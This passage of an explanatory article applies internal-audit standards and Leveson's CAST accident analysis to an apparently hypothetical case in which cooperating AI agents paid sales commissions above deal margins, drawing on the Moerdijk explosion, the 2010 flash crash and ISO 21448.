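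| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The company should compare each commission with the deal's margin before paying it |
| Condition | The company paid $20,000 on a deal with an $18,000 margin, and nobody compared the two |
| Root cause | Nobody was responsible for a comparison that needed figures from several systems |
| Effect | The company lost $2,000 and could lose money on other deals |
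| Significance | Medium, pending a count of similar deals |

Auditors must work with management to identify the root cause where possible, which requires a separate causal analysis. They must also assess the likelihood and impact of the risk and rank the finding by its significance. A single loss of $2,000 is small, but the finding would probably be rated higher if a fifth of all deals lost that much.

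Whether a control was missing or ignored doesn't determine the rating. The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* gives an example in which auditors find that staff often bypass the match between orders, deliveries and invoices to save time. This is a deficiency in operation, because the control exists, and the suggested rating is "high" because the practice could lead to substantial losses. A missing commission check could deserve the same rating if it exposed the company to losses of similar size and likelihood.

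The final report must also name the people responsible for addressing the finding and give a planned completion date. Choosing who to name could be awkward in the invented company, because each of the four system owners can say that their own system works. The owner of the commission plan is a better choice, if that person has the authority to hold a payment and can get the cost from SAP.

### Choosing a criterion when nobody broke a written rule

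An auditor can report the missing control even if the company had no rule against paying more commission than a deal earns, because the IIA doesn't limit criteria to written rules. Criteria can also come from outside frameworks, established practice, undocumented procedures or what a control's design leads people to expect. If the finance team checked large commissions against project costs before the company used agents, that practice could be the criterion. A target margin for each deal could also be one.

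If the existing criteria are inadequate, auditors must discuss them with the board or senior management and identify better ones. Auditors should then tell the managers of the activity which criteria they will use and document what everyone has agreed.

The IIA also publishes Topical Requirements, which set baseline criteria for audits of particular risks. The schedule Seeuws presented in March (*IPPF Update*, 2026) includes cybersecurity, organizational resilience and fraud risk management, but not AI. An auditor therefore can't rely on a single Topical Requirement to answer the whole commission question.

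After a loss, an auditor can easily use hindsight to write a rule that would have prevented it and then blame management for not having that rule. A company may also lose money on a deal deliberately, perhaps to win a customer who will place larger orders later. The auditor should look for evidence that management knew about such losses and accepted them. If management never considered the possibility, the auditor can still report that the company had no way to decide which losses were acceptable, which is fairer than saying that staff broke a rule nobody had made.

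If management accepts the risk and it exceeds what the organization is willing to bear, the chief audit executive must raise the matter with senior management, and then with the board if senior management does not resolve it.

### Whether tolerances should replace pass or fail

In its guidance on generative AI, COSO suggests that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change because these systems produce probabilistic output. It expects organizations to rely more on a set of tolerances than on one pass-or-fail result. A company might set separate limits for accuracy, data leakage, bias and how quickly a model changes. COSO says this in a note about the future and does not present it as a new requirement.

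Auditors have good reason to allow some errors when they test an agent's work. An agent that reads 995 of 1,000 contracts correctly may do better than the employees it replaced, and it would be odd to call it a failed control because of the other five. The PCAOB says that a control doesn't have to work without any deviation to be effective, and the IIA accepts a set percentage of correctly handled transactions as a possible measure of satisfactory control. Using several measures can also reveal a problem that a single score would miss, such as an agent that stays accurate but starts to disclose confidential prices.

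A limit on the number of errors does little to control their cost. An agent that misreads ten contracts out of 1,000 meets a 99% accuracy target, but the total value affected is $100,000 if those contracts are worth $10,000 each and $10 million if they are worth $1 million each. Companies can also loosen a limit after they exceed it, so the auditor should check who set each limit and when.

Tolerances would not have revealed the missing control in the invented deal, because all four agents could stay within every limit. The auditor first has to ask whether anyone compares commission with margin before payment, which is a yes-or-no question. Tolerances are more useful for the agent that reads the contract and supplies the figures.

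## Reviewing an incident in which no component was defective

An auditor who reports a missing control still has to explain how the company came to lack it. Investigators often work backward from a loss until they find something broken. In the invented deal they would find no defect, because the commission traces back to an approved plan and a signed contract, and the outside cost traces back to an order within the SAP agent's limit.

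A review of such an incident may stop too early. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* explains that investigators usually pick a root cause by tracing the chain of events back until they reach one they can label as the cause. They often stop at a human operator because tracing causes further back through a person is hard. An investigator could easily stop at the AI agent for the same reason.

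A review can still establish four things:

- which constraint was missing, meaning a condition that the company should always have enforced
- who could have imposed it
- what each party knew at the time
- why no warning reached anyone who could have stopped the payments

### Accidents in which the safety equipment worked

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) for such reviews. It uses the same theory as STPA, but analysts use STPA to find hazards before a system goes live and CAST to examine a loss that has already happened.

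CAST treats a loss as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a whole department, directs something below it and receives feedback about the results. It acts on a process model, its picture of the current situation. If feedback is missing, wrong or late, that picture can be false, and an instruction that seems sensible can do harm.

Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on June 3, 2014, while staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how the safety equipment contributed:

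1. Staff warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas.
2. The liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level.
3. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out.
4. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control.

The automatic system and the relief valves worked as designed. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites, without an explosion. An investigator looking only for a faulty valve would have missed the outdated tests and the earlier incidents.

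The method also suits losses unrelated to physical safety. *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a data theft at the retailer TJX.

### The five steps of CAST

Leveson set out the method in a 2019 handbook. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of that handbook, lists five steps:

1. Assemble the basic information: the system and its boundary, the loss, the hazard, the missing constraint and the events.
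2. Model the existing control structure.
3. Examine each part of that structure, including why its behavior seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.
5. Recommend changes, assign them to people, and check whether they work.

PwC's published account of the 87 deals has enough detail to begin these steps but not to finish them. Leveson had a similar problem with Moerdijk because the official report left out much of what CAST needs. She filled the gaps with questions the investigators could have asked, and the same approach works here.

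### Assembling the facts

The review should cover the four agents, the orchestration between them, the people who set the commission plan, and the teams that approved the agents' permissions. If it covered only the agents, reviewers could not examine who designed the handoffs.

The loss is that the company paid more in commission than it earned on 87 deals. The hazard, the situation that made this possible, is that the company could pay a commission before anyone had compared it with the deal's full cost. The missing constraint is that commission must not exceed margin unless someone with authority accepts the loss.

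Red Hat, a software company that recommends CAST for reviewing outages, advises writing the timeline without conclusions or blame and including open questions. For the PwC case, this might give:

| What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| The company deployed agents to speed up its process from first contact to payment | Who approved the combined design |
| Each platform's security team approved its own agent's permissions | Whether anyone asked these teams about the other platforms |
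| Oracle posted revenue before the full costs were visible | How late the costs were, and whether an estimate existed |
| Workday updated commission tiers based on the same deals | Whether the plan took costs into account, and who approved it |
| Commission exceeded margin in 87 cases | The total number of deals, the amount lost, and whether management had accepted any of the losses |
| A manual margin analysis revealed the pattern | Why someone ran it then, and whether anyone had run one before |

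### Who controls and informs whom

The next step is to draw the control structure as it was during the nine months. In the diagram below, arrows under "Control" show who can direct or limit what, and arrows under "Information" show what information reaches someone who could use it.

```
CONTROL
Senior management → owner of the commission plan      assumed
Owner of the plan → rules the Workday agent applies   assumed
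Security teams → permissions of their own agents      reported
Orchestration → work of all four agents               reported
Workday agent → commission tiers, bonus eligibility   reported

INFORMATION
Access reviews → security teams                       assumed
Closed deals → Oracle agent                           reported
Sales performance → Workday agent                     reported
Third-party costs → Workday agent                     unknown
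Margin on each deal → someone who can stop payment    missing
```

The missing link explains why no warning arrived. The access reviews produced feedback, but only about permissions, and the permissions were in order.

An auditor should draw the structure from logs and interviews, then ask the people in it to correct the drawing. A design document might show a monthly margin report going to the head of sales, for example, when nobody has opened the report since the agents took over.

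### Why each decision seemed reasonable

For each part of the structure, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest recording its responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and any flaws in its process model.

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) reviews an incident of this kind involving a single AI model. A health system used the model to choose patients for a program of extra care. It enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. The developers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their predicted costs understated their need. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

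The model did what its developers trained it to do. The developers had no better measure of need and knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved a model whose workings they could not inspect. Neither group received feedback on how well it worked in use. Doctors could have caught the problem for referred patients, but they trusted the model and showed a similar bias themselves.

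The same questions for the PwC case give this table, in which the middle column is partly inference:

| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle agent | A deal had closed | Mark the deal's costs as incomplete |
| SAP agent | The cost of the services | Send the cost to Workday |
| Workday agent | Sales performance | Wait for the cost, if its instructions allowed that |
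| Security teams | Their own agent had no conflicting access | Ask what the other agents did with the same deal |
| Designer of the orchestration | Unknown | Hold each commission until someone had checked the margin |
| Owner of the commission plan | Unknown | Cap commission at the margin |

The designer of the orchestration and the owner of the plan had the best chance to impose the constraint, but Acciarri and Sullivan mention neither. An internal auditor would interview the designer and the owner first. The auditor would ask whether the designer knew if the plan took outside costs into account, and whether the owner knew that software would apply a new tier as soon as a deal closed.

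The recommendation depends on what the designer and the payroll department knew. If the designer assumed that payroll checked margins, and payroll assumed that the finance department did, the company needs to make one of them responsible for the check. If both knew about the risk and launched the workflow anyway to meet a deadline, the company needs a better way to approve new workflows.

### Flaws in the structure as a whole

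Some causes don't belong to any one party. The handbook's list includes communication, culture, economics and changes over time.

Economic incentives probably contributed in the PwC case. The company bought the agents to speed up processing, and holding a commission until its costs arrive slows processing down. A designer judged on speed had little reason to add that wait.

Reviewers should also investigate what has changed. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, and recommends monitoring the assumptions behind the original design. Suppose the invented company wrote its commission plan when outside services rarely cost more than half the price of a deal. A 20% commission was safe then, because those costs rarely came near 80% of the price. The company could track the share of deals in which outside services cost more than half the price.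 If that share rose from 5% to 25% in a year, someone should review the plan, even if no deal had lost money yet.

### How well the method works

The best evidence comes from a trial with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described in *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021). The researchers invited more than 60 of the commission's staff to seminars and workshops. Groups of two to five people applied CAST to two real events with an expert's help, then compared their results with the official investigations. The participants noted that the official results lacked most of their findings, including mistaken engineering assumptions and the reasons behind unsafe human behavior. Teams of about four or more were the most consistent.

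This result is encouraging but limited. The participants judged their own findings, an expert in the method guided them, and about a third of them missed some sessions. The trial didn't test whether acting on the extra findings would have prevented later accidents. A team that finds more causes than the official investigators can also be wrong about some of them.

For transactions carried out by software, a company can test some proposed causes by experiment, which is seldom possible after an explosion.

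### Replaying past deals

The auditor can replay past deals to test an explanation for a loss, much as a company can to test a routing change. Suppose the invented company thinks it lost money because commissions went out before costs arrived. It could rerun 1,000 past deals in three versions, with results like these:

| Version | Commission paid above margin |
|---|---|
| Original process | 40 deals |
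| Hold each commission until the costs are posted | 40 deals |
| Hold each commission until the costs are posted, then stop any that exceed the margin | 3 deals |

Waiting makes no difference by itself because the plan ignores costs, so the company pays the same $20,000 on the same deal a few weeks later. Waiting helps only if a person or system then takes the cost into account. When the replay includes that step, it holds 37 commissions for a person to decide on, but three still get through because the supplier sent an extra bill after payment. Without the replay, the company might have introduced the wait and considered the problem solved.

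For a fair comparison, the auditor should rerun both the original process and the new version in the copy of the system, rather than compare the new version with the historical results. If the original process lost money on 40 deals in real life but on only five in the replay, the copy differs from the real system in some important way, and its other results can't be trusted.

The replay must also show each agent only the data that was on file when it acted. If the test copy of SAP contains today's data, it will include every cost from the start, and the agents will seem to have had more information than they did.

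A replay becomes less reliable as the agents depart from their original actions. If the SAP agent picks a different supplier in the rerun, the old supplier's final bill no longer applies, and nobody knows what the new one would have charged. A replay also cannot show how people would respond to a change. For example, salespeople who wait longer for their commissions might start to sell different products.

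### Agents that vary and models that disappear

Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so one rerun of one deal is weak evidence.

Suppose the Workday agent notices something odd about a contract and asks for a review in 30% of runs. The auditor runs the deal once in the original version and once in a new version whose changes don't affect this behavior. There is a 21% chance (70% × 30%) that the agent misses the problem in the original and catches it in the new version, which would make the changes look effective. Running the deal 20 times in each version would make the auditor much less likely to be misled by chance.

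The auditor can run a whole set of deals in both versions and look at the ones that come out differently. Suppose 20 do. If the change made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to come out better or worse. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then happen only about 4% of the time, so 15 better and 5 worse is fairly good evidence that the change helps. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would happen by chance about half the time.

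By the time an auditor finds a nine-month-old problem, the vendor may have withdrawn the original model or updated it under the same name. The company can still rerun the deals with the new model, but this only shows how the new model behaves. Even if the new model avoids the losses, the auditor can't conclude that the old one caused them, because the vendor may have changed several things at once.

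The auditor can still answer some questions from the joined record of each deal. For example, a spreadsheet of the recorded price, cost and commission is enough to check whether a limit on commissions would have stopped the $20,000 payment. But without the old model, nobody can find out whether the old Workday agent would have objected if it had received the cost.

Companies should save each agent's inputs, outputs, instructions and model version as the agent works. They should also ask vendors how long an old model will remain available, and run any replay that needs it before it is withdrawn.

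### The market crash of May 6, 2010

Regulators faced a larger version of this problem after the "flash crash" of 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, investigated together. They released preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

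According to the regulators, investors were already nervous about European debt, and by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. One large investor then started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 stock index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the contracts' value at about $4.1 billion and reports that the seller apparently wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. No trader had changed its position in that contract by as much in a single day that year.

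The investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold regardless of price or time and finished within about 20 minutes.

CNNMoney (2010) reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. The regulators found that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

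All this trading raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The program set its sales target from volume alone. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was 9,000. If traders resold the same contracts to one another and volume reached 200,000, the target rose to 18,000. In Leveson's terms, the program had a false process model, because its rule assumed that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales.

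An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The selling program had no such constraint. But the disruption had already spread to individual stocks, where buyers also became scarce.

People still disagreed about the cause. MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline. On the same day, a CFTC commissioner wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Other explanations included a hedge fund's large purchase of options and movements in the dollar and the yen. The data firm Nanex argued that some traders had flooded the market with quotes to slow down their competitors.

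In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market and contributing to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). That doesn't make him the sole cause, and the selling program would have followed its 9% rule without him. But investigators who find a bad interaction should still look for misconduct.

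### A standard for hazards without a fault

Carmakers already have a standard for this kind of problem. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". BSI, the British standards body, explains that it deals with hazardous behavior that occurs without any fault. For example, a braking system's camera might have no defect and still fail to recognize a pedestrian against a low sun.

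The standard distinguishes an insufficient specification from insufficient performance. The same distinction is useful for agents:

| Kind of insufficiency | In a car | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody required the car to slow down in thick fog | Nobody required a comparison of commission with margin |
| Performance | The camera can't recognize a pedestrian in low sun | An agent can't reliably read complicated contracts |

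A better model might fix the contract reading, but it won't supply a requirement that nobody has written.

The ISO standard also has a clause on what to observe after a vehicle goes on sale and how to evaluate and resolve problems. A company that uses agents needs a similar process, because customers and suppliers will eventually produce kinds of deals that nobody tested the agents on.

The ISO standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, so it doesn't help with fraud. It is also due for revision. An auditor can use its categories but can't cite it as a rule that the company broke, because it creates no obligations for finance departments.

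### Whether "no defect" excuses the people responsible

A finding that every part worked can help whoever chose the parts avoid blame. Acciarri and Sullivan describe the case as the normal operation of a system that "no one thought to govern", but people approved the agents, connected them, and were responsible for the commission plan.

Leveson wants investigators to leave blame to the courts, because people hide information when they expect punishment, and because punishing someone doesn't remove the reasons for what they did. This is a good rule for interviews, and the report can still be specific. CAST covers each party's responsibilities, its authority and the information it received. Investigators can record that the plan's owner could have capped commissions but never received a margin report, or that the owner received three such reports and did nothing.

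Leveson also assumes that almost nobody intends to cause an accident. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, where the operators may be the first to get hurt, but less safe to assume in finance, where a person can profit from a weak control. In the PwC case, an auditor should check whether a few salespeople closed most of the 87 deals. If five out of 100 had closed 60 of them, those five may have noticed that deals with high outside costs paid just as well as better ones. They may also just sell the products that need outside help, so the auditor should read their messages and contracts before accusing anyone.

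If the auditor finds signs of fraud, a separate investigation should handle them. Otherwise, employees will have good reason to doubt the promise that the review is meant for learning.

### Testing for hindsight

Once people know about the 87 deals, the missing rule looks obvious. The handbook's summary treats phrases such as "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs that an investigator is relying on hindsight. An auditor can search a draft report for these phrases and replace each one with what the person knew, what they were trying to do and what they would have given up by choosing the alternative.

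A company can also test how obvious the rule was by giving the pre-launch design documents to a few qualified people who haven't heard about the losses and asking them what could go wrong. If four out of five mention commissions on deals with high outside costs, that is good evidence that a reasonable review would have caught the problem. If none of them does, the report should not suggest that the designers were careless.

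Leveson describes a study of a fertilizer plant in which a team of experts used HAZOP, a traditional method for finding hazards, before the plant went into operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply under certain conditions. This gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire, after which the missing requirement was easy to identify.

Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that determining the cause of an accident is more a social process than a logical one and can never be completely free of bias. Auditors should therefore keep the evidence for each conclusion so that someone with a different view can check it.

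### One root cause or several

Under the IIA's standards, auditors should identify the root cause of a finding where possible. This is hard to reconcile with CAST, which produces a model of all the factors behind an accident and how they interact, according to JRC's (2018) comparison of investigation methods for the European Union. *The Field Guide* (2017), a handbook on human error, also denies that accidents have a root cause and describes their causes as "each necessary and only jointly sufficient".

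The invented deal fits that description. The company lost $2,000 because outside services cost $82,000, the salesperson moved into the 20% tier, the plan paid commission on price, and nobody compared commission with margin. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the loss, so the arithmetic gives no reason to call one of them the root cause.

An auditor can still complete the finding by listing several causes and explaining which ones the company can change. The company can't always control the price of outside services, and it may want higher tiers to motivate its staff. But it can change the plan or add the comparison. The auditor might therefore name two causes: the plan ignored outside costs, and nobody was responsible for checking the result. The price of outside services and the higher tiers belong in the description of what happened.

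Leveson gives every accident the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. Managers would learn nothing from audit reports that all gave this cause. A report can also make too many recommendations to act on. A 2024 CAST analysis of an incident involving laboratory tests, listed by MIT PSAS, produced dozens of recommendations on top of the changes made after the original investigation. A replay can help set priorities by showing which changes reduce losses the most.

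### What the review should produce

The last step of CAST turns the analysis into changes. For the invented company, the results could fit in a short table:

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Pay no commission above the deal's margin unless the plan's owner accepts the loss in writing |
| Owner | The head of sales compensation, who can hold a payment and see the costs in SAP |
| Monitor | A weekly list of completed deals on which commission exceeded margin, sent to the owner and the finance department |
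| Check | A test deal every quarter that should trigger a hold, and a review of the results after three months |

The monitor should not depend on the orchestrator for its data, because it would then miss the cost of any purchase order the orchestrator dropped.

The handbook's summary also calls for feedback on whether each recommendation worked. The company in the PwC case had nearly ten losses a month. If it added a hold on excessive commissions and then had a month with no losses and ten held commissions, the hold probably prevented the losses. If it held no commissions that month, the auditor should look up the month's deals with the highest outside costs and recalculate their margins by hand.
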